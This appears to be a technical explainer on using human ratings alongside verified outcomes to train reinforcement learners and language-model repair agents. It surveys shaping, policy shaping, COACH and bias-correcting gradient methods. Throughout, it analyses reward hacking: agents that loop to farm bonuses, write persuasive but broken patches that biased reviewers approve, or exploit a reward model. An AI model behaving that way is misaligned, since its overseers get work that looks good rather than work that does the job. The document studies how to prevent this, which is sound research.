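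In these tests, a person had finished training the rating model before the agent began learning from reward. Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning. A weight that falls after every episode would be too low by the time a late trainer arrived, so they made the weight depend on how recently the trainer had given feedback in similar situations. For example, a reviewer who had just rated database repairs would influence the agent's next database repair but have little effect on its user interface work.

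Both methods did better than SARSA(λ) alone in this setting. Even in the weakest condition, control sharing on cart pole with a late start, the agent earned almost twice as much reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers. Overall results were best when the trainer started in the first episode. In the episodes after the trainer started, though, agents that had already learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth.

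### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide the agent toward the original goal. Gradually reducing the weight on this extra reward limits the harm if it is badly designed. A designer can also choose extra rewards that never change the best policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward for riding a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

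A repair agent could do the same. Suppose it earns 1 for a successful repair and a bonus of 0.1 each time it writes a test that reproduces the bug. After writing the test, it can either use it to finish the repair, which always succeeds, or delete it and write it again. Each action takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the agent finishes the repair, it earns 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. If it writes and deletes the test forever, it earns 0.1 every second step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) = 5.03, so the best policy under this reward never repairs anything.

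Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe bonuses that avoid this problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, let the potential be 0.1 when the test exists and 0 otherwise, including after the repair. Writing the test adds a reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and deleting it adds a reward of −0.1. The deletion happens one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.099, and the two rewards sum to zero.

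| Reward | Write and delete forever | Finish the repair |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0.99 |
| Plain bonus of 0.1 | 5.03 | 1.09 |
| Potential-based bonus | 0 | 0.99 |

The agent still gets an early reward for writing the test, but pays it back when it finishes.

The general proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

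Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The agent doesn't choose the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the last term vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If episodes do end, the designer should set the potential of every final state to zero, or the agent could gain reward by ending in a state with a high potential. The total reward of every policy then changes by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

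The proof holds for any potential, even one based on badly biased ratings. A poor potential can slow learning, because it rewards the wrong steps early on, but it can't make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know more about the task.

### Ratings of actions make a poor potential

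Potentials describe states, whereas reviewers mostly judge actions. Method 8 tried to bridge this difference by using the highest predicted rating in each state as the state's potential:

$$\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

This discards most of what reviewers know. Suppose they would give 0.9 to reproducing the bug and 0.2 to guessing at a fix in one situation, but 0.9 and 0.8 in another. Both situations have a potential of 0.9, although the choice of action matters far more in the first. Knox and Stone thought this was why method 8 had so little effect, since ratings seemed to show which action was better in a state but not which state was better. They added that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states.

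Researchers later extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The middle terms still cancel, but the first term, Φ(s, a), now depends on the agent's choice. The value the agent learns for each action is too low by Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add that amount back when comparing actions.

For an agent that keeps a separate value for each state and action, this is the same as using Φ as the starting values of Q. SARSA changes each value in proportion to its prediction error, and rearranging the error for the shaped reward R + F gives

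$$R+\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a) = R+\gamma\,[Q+\Phi](s',a')-[Q+\Phi](s,a)$$

The right side is the error of an agent that uses Q + Φ as its values and receives no bonus. The ratings are therefore a first guess that outcomes gradually overwrite. This also explains why method 4 can use a constant weight. Knox and Stone (2012) note that, under some conditions, the method is equivalent to using Ĥ as a potential over states and actions.

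### A potential that changes during training

A rating such as "good step" is closer to a reward than to a potential. Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from 2015, was meant to accept such ratings directly and still preserve the best policy. It learns a potential during training by treating the negative of each rating as a reward. When the potential has settled, it satisfies on average

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{rating}} + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

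so the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the rating. In the end the agent simply receives the rating as extra reward, which is what the method was supposed to avoid.

The mistake was in the correction the agent applies when it chooses an action. The 2015 proof assumed that the agent only had to add back the potential's initial value, so the correction would be zero if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including the original method's first author, show that the agent has to add back the current potential at each step.

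The test used a two-by-two grid where reaching the goal earned 1 point and an "expert" gave 1 point for every move away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. If the bonus equals the expert's rating, an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by finishing or 1/(1 − 0.3²) = 1.10 by stepping away and back forever. Agents using the original method never settled on the shortest route, even with much more exploration. Agents using the corrected method did, but they learned more slowly than agents given no advice, even when the expert's advice was good.

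Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and separately learns the long-term value of following the advice. It adds this second value to Q only when choosing actions, with a weight that falls steadily to zero. PIES is a form of action biasing that accounts for the advice an action will lead to later as well as the rating it gets now.

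PIES found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on cart pole. But the researchers chose the speed of decay to suit the advice. On the small grid, they removed bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A company that doesn't know how good its ratings are can't choose the speed so well.

### Ratings as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid turning feedback into a number of reward points. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that the person knows the answer and that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action is

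$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8, a lead of one label gives a probability of 80% and a lead of two gives 94%. With C = 0.55, even a lead of three gives only 65%. At C = 0.5, labels carry no information and the formula always gives 50%.

The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own, which it has learned from reward, and rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose its experience gives a 60% chance that reproducing the bug is better than guessing, and two reviewers said reproducing it was right. The combined probability is 0.60 × 0.94 divided by (0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.06), or 96%.

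Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. A score of 0 means no better than learning without feedback, and 1 is the highest possible reward. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labeled half the actions and got 80% of those labels right, Advise scored higher than action biasing on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

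The methods differed more clearly when labels were unreliable. In Pac-Man with 55% of labels correct, Advise scored −0.01, action biasing −0.33 and control sharing −2.87. Advise was given the labels' true reliability, while the other methods used settings the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. Adding feedback to the reward could also lead agents into endless loops, as in the bicycle example, when feedback was rare or often wrong.

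The other methods' performance also depended on the size of the task. On a larger version of Frogger, action biasing, control sharing and added reward had almost no effect, because their weights decayed before the agent had learned much. Advise still helped with its settings unchanged. The repair company will therefore probably need to choose a new decay rate if it gives its agent harder bugs.

Advise still needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed most of the benefit. Assuming perfect labels sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

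The simulated teacher made random errors, which cancel as labels accumulate, but reviewers with a bias gap are a much harder case. Suppose the company treats approvals as "right" labels and sets C to 0.8. After ten ratings of each option, persuasive patches typically have 9 approvals and 1 rejection, a margin of 8, while honest repairs have 7 and 3, a margin of 4. If exactly one option is best, the labels then favor the patch by (0.8/0.2)⁴ = 256 to 1. After 20 ratings of each, the odds are about 65,000 to 1. Outcomes favor the honest repair, but Advise treats each rating as much stronger evidence than an outcome provides, so equal numbers of outcomes and ratings wouldn't correct the error. Advise doesn't reduce the ratings' influence over time, so the company would have to add a decay.

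### Ratings as advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues built their finding that people rate improvement into an algorithm called COACH, which treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where V(s) is the average value of the agent's usual behavior in that state. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, which fits trainers' habit of giving less praise once the agent has learned something.

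Many reinforcement learners have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After a rating f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where α is the learning rate and the gradient ∇ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive ratings make the action more likely, and negative ones make it less likely. If ratings equal the advantage on average, COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve.

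A rater who is equally generous to every action in a state does no lasting harm. The average effect of adding a constant c to every rating is

$$c\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s) = c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A bias gap doesn't cancel. COACH as tested uses no task reward, so reviewers who prefer persuasive patches would train the agent to write them, and no outcome would push back. MacGlashan and colleagues expected that COACH could be combined with task reward but didn't test this.

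The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. One of them taught it five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviors and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer praised the robot heavily for staying still near the ball, then gave it a single small reward for the same thing. TAMER lowered its prediction of the rating for staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive rating, however small, makes the action more likely.

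### Ratings in deep networks

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, apply the idea of adding ratings at the point of choice to neural networks. One network learns Q from the task reward, another learns Ĥ from ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha_q\, \hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

In a simulated maze, the agent received ratings on only 20% of steps, after a random delay and during the first 30 episodes. It still learned faster than agents that used only the reward or only the ratings, and it stayed ahead after the ratings stopped. A robot car trained using a person's facial expressions also learned a good route, even though the software that read them confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time.

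These tests used noisy and missing ratings, not ratings that consistently favored the wrong action. The network Ĥ also keeps making predictions after people stop rating, so their feedback would continue to influence the agent until the company reduced α_h to zero.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) adds ratings to the reward instead. A person reviews recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and situations as good or bad. Several networks learn to predict these marks. The agent then earns an extra point for taking the action the networks predict is best, but only if their predictions are close enough to each other. It also earns a similar bonus for good situations.

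FRESH scored about 180 in the Atari game Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. Other deep learning methods of the time had done poorly at both games, where rewards are rare or arrive late. The agreement rule helps when the agent reaches a situation unlike any the person has rated. It doesn't protect against bias, because all the networks learn from the same ratings. The bonus also isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best if it never fades.

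### Choosing a route

For an agent that estimates Q, the best-supported choice is to let ratings influence which actions the agent tries, learn Q from outcomes alone, and reduce the ratings' weight to zero. The company should also make the agent keep trying some repairs that reviewers dislike, at least until it has enough outcomes to compare the repairs. Most of the evidence comes from simple games and a few trainers, so it is a better guide to where to add ratings than to how much they would help a repair agent.

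Knox and Stone also limit their 2010 results to agents that estimate Q. A repair agent built on a language model often learns its policy directly, in which case the company would have to correct the training updates instead.

| Route | Effect on the best policy | Need for decay | What goes wrong when raters err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Can change it | Yes, to zero | The agent pursues approval, and inflated values remain for a while after the ratings fade |
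| Potential over states | None | No | Learning slows down |
| Potential over states and actions | None, if the agent adds the current potential back when choosing | No | Learning slows down |
| Starting values | None | No, outcomes overwrite them | The agent may not try good actions that start with low values |
| Action choice only | None once the weight is zero | Yes, to zero | The agent tries the wrong actions early and may never test better ones |
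| Policy shaping | None if errors are random and the reliability estimate is sound | Not for random errors, but yes for a bias gap | Repeated errors make the agent almost certain of the wrong action |
| Person as critic (COACH) | Ratings alone define it | Not applicable without a task reward | A shared offset cancels, but a bias gap becomes part of the goal |

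## Combining both signals in language model training

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the reward. It then moves each parameter in the direction that raises the reward.

The program can't compute this list for every task the model might face, so it averages over a batch of examples. If the company scores its agent's repairs by their outcomes, the gradient is correct on average but noisy, because few repairs have known outcomes. Scoring them by ratings allows a much larger batch, which makes the gradient steadier but points it in a slightly wrong direction. The company again has to combine an unbiased estimate with a biased one, but now each estimate is a long list of numbers, and the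 company has to combine them thousands of times.

Training on human ratings over many steps makes their bias more harmful relative to their noise. If every batch is new, the noise pushes the model in a different direction at each step and largely cancels out, but the bias pushes it in the same direction every time and becomes part of what the agent pursues.

Most experiments in this area use an AI judge, a reward model, or correct labels that researchers flipped at random instead of quick human ratings. Random flips are an easy case because they bring preferences closer to an even split without changing which answer is usually preferred. Human raters may overrate confident explanations, judge an agent against its past behavior, or get tired. No one has yet used later outcomes to test how well these methods handle such errors.

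### Correcting the gradient without adding bias

*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) applies a control variate to the gradient. Its method, PP-SSL, computes three average gradients at each step:

- g_Y comes from n checked examples, scored by their outcomes.
- g_R comes from the same n examples, scored by their ratings.
- G_R comes from N other examples that have only ratings.

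It then combines them:

$$\hat g = g_Y + \lambda\,(G_R - g_R)$$

Like the earlier control variate, the correction averages to zero if both groups of examples come from the same population, so the ratings' bias cancels out.

The best λ changes as the model learns, so PP-SSL adjusts it during training. It can do this without knowing the true gradient. The expected squared length of an unbiased gradient estimate equals the squared length of the true gradient plus the estimate's variance. λ affects only the variance, so the λ that minimizes the expected squared length also minimizes the variance.

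PP-SSL still has the variance floor of every unbiased correction, which extra ratings can't lower.

### How ABC-Align trades bias for noise

Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by letting some bias back in. ABC stands for adaptive bias control. Their method, ABC-Align, uses the same three gradients but has two coefficients:

$$\hat g = g_R + a\,(g_Y-g_R) + b\,(G_R-g_R)$$

The coefficient a sets how much of the ratings' bias the outcomes correct, and b reduces noise in the same way as λ. Let g be the true gradient and B the bias of a rating-based gradient. The expected value of the estimate is then

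$$(g+B) + a\,(-B) + b\cdot 0 = g + (1-a)B$$

A bias of (1 − a)B therefore remains whenever a is below 1, and b has no effect on it. Several simpler methods are special cases:

| a | b | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Outcomes only |
| 0 | 1 | Ratings only |
| 1 | λ | PP-SSL |
| Adjusted during training | Adjusted during training | ABC-Align |

With a large pool of ratings and the best b for a given a, the formula becomes a weighted average of two estimates from earlier sections. The control variate estimate gets weight a, and the raw ratings get weight 1 − a. The control variate estimate has no bias and a variance of S/n, where

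$$S = \sigma_Y^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_R^2}$$

Here σ_Y² and σ_R² are the variances of the outcome-based and rating-based gradients for one example, and C is their covariance. S is the part of the outcomes' variance that the ratings can't explain. The raw ratings have almost no variance but a bias of B, so

$$\text{MSE}(a) = (1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best choice:

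$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

The same formula works for the company's estimate of its success rate. With a correlation of 0.5, S is 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18, so S/n is 0.0036 for 50 outcomes. The squared bias is 0.0100, so a* is 0.0100/0.0136, or 0.74.

| Estimate of the success rate | MSE |
|---|---|
| 50 outcomes alone | 0.0048 |
| Control variate | 0.0036 |
| Best blend of outcomes and raw ratings | 0.0033 |
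| ABC-Align's formula | 0.0026 |

The estimate is about as precise as one from 91 outcomes alone, but it still has a bias of 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.026. More ratings won't remove this bias, but more outcomes reduce it because a* rises with n. With 500 outcomes, a* is 0.97 and the remaining bias is about 0.0035.

The expected training gradient is a times the gradient of the outcomes plus (1 − a) times the gradient of the ratings. Holding a at 0.74 is therefore the same, on average, as training on a combined reward with a weight of w = 0.26 on ratings, so some of the ratings' bias remains. The honest repair still beats the persuasive patch, because the patch wins only when w exceeds 0.43. But if the patch were less than 9 percentage points worse than the honest repair, the same bias gap of 0.35 would put it ahead.

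These figures also assume that the company knows the bias. It has only an estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.067, so it could easily choose a worse value of a and lose much of the improvement.

### Finding the coefficients during training

PP-SSL's way of tuning λ fails when *a* can change too, because a biased gradient may be short without being accurate. Suppose that, for one parameter, the true gradient is +1 and the ratings' gradient is −0.2. The shortest weighted average of the two would give the ratings about 83% of the weight, so the gradients would cancel and the model would stop learning.

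Frankel and colleagues fix this by estimating how closely the bias aligns with the true gradient and subtracting the effect of that alignment from the squared length. They split the checked examples in half, then compare the gradient from one half with the bias measured on the other. If they used the same examples for both, they would mistake shared noise for real alignment.

They prove that, over T steps, the average MSE approaches that of the best fixed pair of coefficients, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes new checked examples at every step, but the company has only 50 outcomes and would have to reuse them. The noise in those outcomes would then push the model in the same direction each time, much as a bias does, so 2,000 training steps wouldn't provide 2,000 independent checks.

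### Results with simulated and real raters

Frankel and colleagues first trained a reward model on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels on a small share of the pairs, as trusted labels, and randomly flipped some labels on the rest. In the hardest setting, they kept 1% of the labels and flipped 20% of the others. The reward model trained with ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of new pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. When only 5% were flipped, ABC-Align with 1% trusted labels did better than training on ten times as many trusted labels alone.

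They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. They flipped 10% of the labels outside the trusted set and measured how often the trained model favored the right answer.

| Share of trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
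|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 10% or 30%, best result | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

ABC-Align with 5% trusted labels did better than training on 30% trusted labels alone. This comparison measures whether the model can recognize better answers, not whether it writes them.

The third experiment is closest to the repair company's problem, because the trusted signal was an outcome. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each grade-school math problem. A checker marked the solutions to some problems, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when the checker covered 5% of the training problems and 75.2% when it covered 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

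The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. They normalized checker results and reward-model scores separately, then combined the gradients. Adding the two rewards first would give a different result, because the source with the larger spread would dominate the combined standard deviation.

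Allowing some bias explains only part of ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL. In one reward-model test, ABC-Align scored 0.68 and PP-SSL 0.64 with automatically tuned coefficients. With the best fixed coefficients for each method, they scored about 0.69 and 0.67, which cut the lead from 4 points to 2. Using PP-SSL with a carefully chosen λ might close much of the gap.

### What a gain from a useless rater can mean

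Random flips aren't biased toward any kind of answer, so Frankel and colleagues also used real reward models that gave higher scores to certain styles, such as longer answers. The table shows results with 5% trusted labels. Training on those labels alone scored 0.66.

| Rater's agreement with the trusted labels | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
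| 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The rater in the last row was a scoring layer with random weights, and it agreed with the trusted labels only half the time, no better than chance. PP-SSL gained nothing from it, as expected. Puzzlingly, ABC-Align gained 5 points, rising from 0.66 to 0.71. Frankel and colleagues explain that ABC-Align relies more on the trusted labels as the rater gets worse. That could explain a score that stayed at 0.66, but not the gain.

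A rater with 50% agreement can still provide useful information if it is usually right about one kind of answer and usually wrong about another. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain for an untrained layer, and PP-SSL could have used the same information. More plausibly, the extra labels acted as regularization, keeping the model from fitting the peculiarities of its roughly 3,900 trusted labels. The gain could also be partly chance. ABC-Align did better with the rater that agreed 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82%, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

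Repeating the test with many random raters would show whether the gain is real. Comparing the gain with that from ordinary regularization on the trusted labels would show whether the rater contributed anything. Until both checks are done, the result isn't evidence that ABC-Align can extract information from worthless ratings.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on math problems with rewards from an AI judge and, as a control, trained another copy with coin flips as the reward. Accuracy on a standard test rose by 4.65 points with the judge and by 0.65 with the coin flips, which is within the noise. Without the control, readers couldn't tell how much of the first gain came from the judge's information, especially since earlier research had found that random rewards can improve models of this family.

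### Removing the remaining bias over time

ABC-Align's remaining bias, (1 − a)B, keeps training from settling exactly where the outcomes alone would lead. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that removes it gradually. At each step it measures the difference between the rating-based and outcome-based gradients on the checked examples and adds it to a running average, ξ. It then subtracts (1 − a)ξ from the gradient, which leaves a bias of

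$$(1-a)(B-\xi)$$

As ξ approaches B, this goes to zero even if a stays below 1.

The bias changes as the model changes, so the variant tracks it by using larger update steps for ξ than for the model. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the model's shrinks faster. In one schedule, the step sizes are proportional to t^(−2/3) for ξ and 1/t for the model, where t is the number of steps so far. The average squared error in ξ then also shrinks in proportion to t^(−2/3), so taking eight times as many steps cuts it to a quarter.

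The guarantee comes from a proof rather than an experiment. This variant also needs a steady supply of new checked examples to remove the bias while keeping the lower noise. If the company kept reusing the same 50 repairs, ξ would settle on the bias measured in those 50. Subtracting ξ would then turn the estimate back into an ordinary control variate, with an MSE of about 0.0037 instead of 0.0026.

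### When the trusted labels come from another model

PP-SSL and ABC-Align assume that the checked and unchecked examples come from the same population. For the repair company, outcomes arrive a month late, so they always come from an older version of the agent.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for this difference. Their first method, debiased DPO, works in four steps:

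1. Compute the DPO training loss on the large set of pairs with AI labels.
2. Ask the AI judge to label the human-labeled pairs too.
3. For each of those pairs, subtract the loss with the human label from the loss with the AI label. The average difference estimates the bias.
4. Subtract this estimate from the loss in step 1.

Step 3 weights each pair by the current model's probability of producing it, divided by the source's probability of producing it. Suppose the old repair agent wrote polished repairs 10% of the time and the current one writes them 30% of the time. Each old polished repair then counts three times, and a pair of them counts nine times. These weights can become very uneven, so a few pairs may determine the whole correction.

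The method assumes that the tasks in both sets come from the same population and that the source of the human-labeled pairs had some chance of producing anything the current model can produce. Debiased DPO also assumes that every answer has a fixed quality score and that the probability of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Under these and some technical conditions, Xia and colleagues show that the loss in true reward is at most of the order of

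$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \nu^{1/2}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

where N and n are the numbers of AI-labeled and human-labeled pairs, ν is how often the two kinds of label disagree, and v measures how complicated the set of possible policies is. The last term is the error in the weights. Human labels matter less when the judge rarely disagrees with people, because ν multiplies both terms that involve them. Halving the second term would take 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stronger conditions.

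The bound is more useful for understanding these relationships than for calculating a number. In front of the brackets, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ε is a lower limit on the probability of any answer. A language model gives almost any particular long answer a tiny probability, so 1/ε is enormous.

The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the starting model's, without assuming fixed quality scores. It bases the estimate on AI verdicts and then subtracts their weighted bias. Xia and colleagues prove that, for evaluating a fixed model, a version of this estimate is as precise as possible in large samples if the judge's errors also become negligible. The proof doesn't cover training a model.

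The tests used movie reviews, summaries and dialogue, with judges adjusted to favor the first answer, the longer answer, or answers the judge itself would be likely to write. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. When 20% of the pairs had target labels, both methods did better than training on the mixed labels and approached the performance of models trained on all the available correct labels. But the target labels came from AI models in all three tasks, so the tests show only that the methods can correct one model toward another. They don't show whether the methods can correct a model toward human judgments.

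Debiased DPO gives its correction full weight, like PP-SSL with λ fixed at 1. In the running example, that setting did only slightly better than using the outcomes alone, so a company with few trusted labels should tune the weight.

### Letting the outcome decide first

A different approach uses both signals on every example but doesn't let a rating overrule an outcome. Tao and colleagues do this in HERO, which trains language models on math problems with an automatic checker and a reward model. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and the checker sorts them into passes and failures. HERO then ranks the answers by reward-model score within each group and rescales the scores to a narrow range:

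$$r = \begin{cases}-\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the answer failed}\\ 1-\beta + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it passed}\end{cases}$$

Here u ranges from 0 for the lowest score in the group to 1 for the highest. When α and β are both 0.05, a failed answer gets a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and a passed answer gets one between 0.95 and 1.05.

Suppose the agent tries to fix the same bug four times, and the company compares HERO with a plain sum that gives the outcome and the score half the weight each.

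| Repair | Outcome | Reward-model score | Plain sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and sound | Pass | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Clear and sound | Pass | 4 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| Persuasive but broken | Fail | 6 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Careless and broken | Fail | −2 | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The plain sums average 1.5, so GRPO would reinforce the persuasive patch most and would not reinforce the plain repair. With HERO the average is 0.5, so GRPO would reinforce both sound repairs and discourage both broken ones.

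HERO still ranks the answers when all of them fail, which gives GRPO something to learn from and may help the model move toward a solution. This would be riskier for the repair agent. On a bug it never fixes, ratings alone would determine what it learns, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify small rating differences into full-sized updates. The agent would therefore learn to write persuasive patches if reviewers favor them.

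Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table shows its average scores on new problems.

| Reward | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

After training on hard-to-check problems instead, the model scored 56.8 on the easy-to-check tests with HERO and 47.4 with the checker alone, which was slightly below its starting score of 48.2. A second model, trained on the easy-to-check problems, gained less from HERO. On one of the two hard-to-check tests, it scored lower with HERO (28.4) than with the checker alone (31.6).

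The researchers also tried simply adding the reward model's scores to the checker's, using three different weights. The best weight gave 58.7 on the easy-to-check problems and 61.4 on one hard-to-check test, barely above the checker alone (58.3 and 61.0). HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2.

Ranking the failures mattered more than ranking the passes. Giving failures graded scores and passes a flat score raised the result from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy-to-check problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. A reward model ten times larger made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having some ranking where the checker gives none, which is also where biased ratings would have the most influence.

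Training on the reward model alone shows why the checker is needed. The average score on hard-to-check problems rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then almost to zero.

HERO's protection depends on the checker's accuracy. If a correct answer fails the check, even a high score can't raise its reward above that of any answer that passed. A wrong answer that passes earns at least 0.95, and a persuasive one may earn more than a correct answer. The checker that Tao and colleagues recommend passed no wrong answers in a sample of 750 answers to difficult problems, but it recognized only 68.4% of correct answers. Software tests can pass wrong answers more often. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1% of passing patches were wrong. With tests like those, HERO would encourage the agent to make its wrong patches persuasive.

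HERO also needs an outcome for every answer it trains on, so it suits a company with fast automatic tests. A company that waits a month for 50 results is better suited to the control variate methods.

### Replacing outcomes with a critic

Once a company has collected many outcomes, it can train a model to predict them and use the predictions as the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-free policy optimization (RFPO). It is "reward-free" only in that training needs no new outcomes.

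The predictor is the critic from an ordinary training run, where it learned to estimate the chance that a partly written solution would be correct when finished. Li and colleagues trained theirs on math problems with a checker and then stopped updating it. The finished critic scored a correct attempt higher than an incorrect attempt at the same problem about 84% of the time.

Its scores had a length bias. Among attempts at the same problem with the same result, longer ones scored lower. When Li and colleagues used the raw scores as the reward, the average response shrank by 73% within 100 training steps because the model had stopped reasoning.

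They corrected the bias in two steps, using 512 attempts with known results:

1. They measured how the score changed with length among correct attempts and among incorrect ones, and subtracted this effect. Comparing attempts with the same result preserved any real link between length and correctness, which corrections based on preferences alone can remove.
2. They chose a cutoff and gave a reward of 1 to attempts above it and 0 to the rest. The cutoff made the share of rewarded attempts equal the share that the checker had passed.

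The second step limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the critic, because raising a score beyond the cutoff adds no reward. Without the cutoff, accuracy on one competition test rose to 29.2%, higher than the 25.0% reached with real labels, but then fell. With the cutoff, accuracy is more stable but doesn't reach that peak. A persuasive but incorrect patch that scores above the cutoff would still be rewarded.

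Li and colleagues then trained the same starting model for 300 steps with checker labels on all attempts, a random half, or none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| Labels during training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 100% | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
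| 0% | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the critic matches real labels, but their results don't rule out a modest loss from removing the labels. The averages are close, but training with full labels raised the average by only 1.8 points, which left little room for a difference. Training with the critic alone raised it by 1.1 points. On AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems, the model trained without labels did worse than the starting model. Each row of the table also comes from a single trained model.

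Training the critic took about 560,000 checker results, more than the roughly 307,000 saved by the 300 steps without labels. The method would save checker results overall if a company could reuse one critic for several rounds of training.

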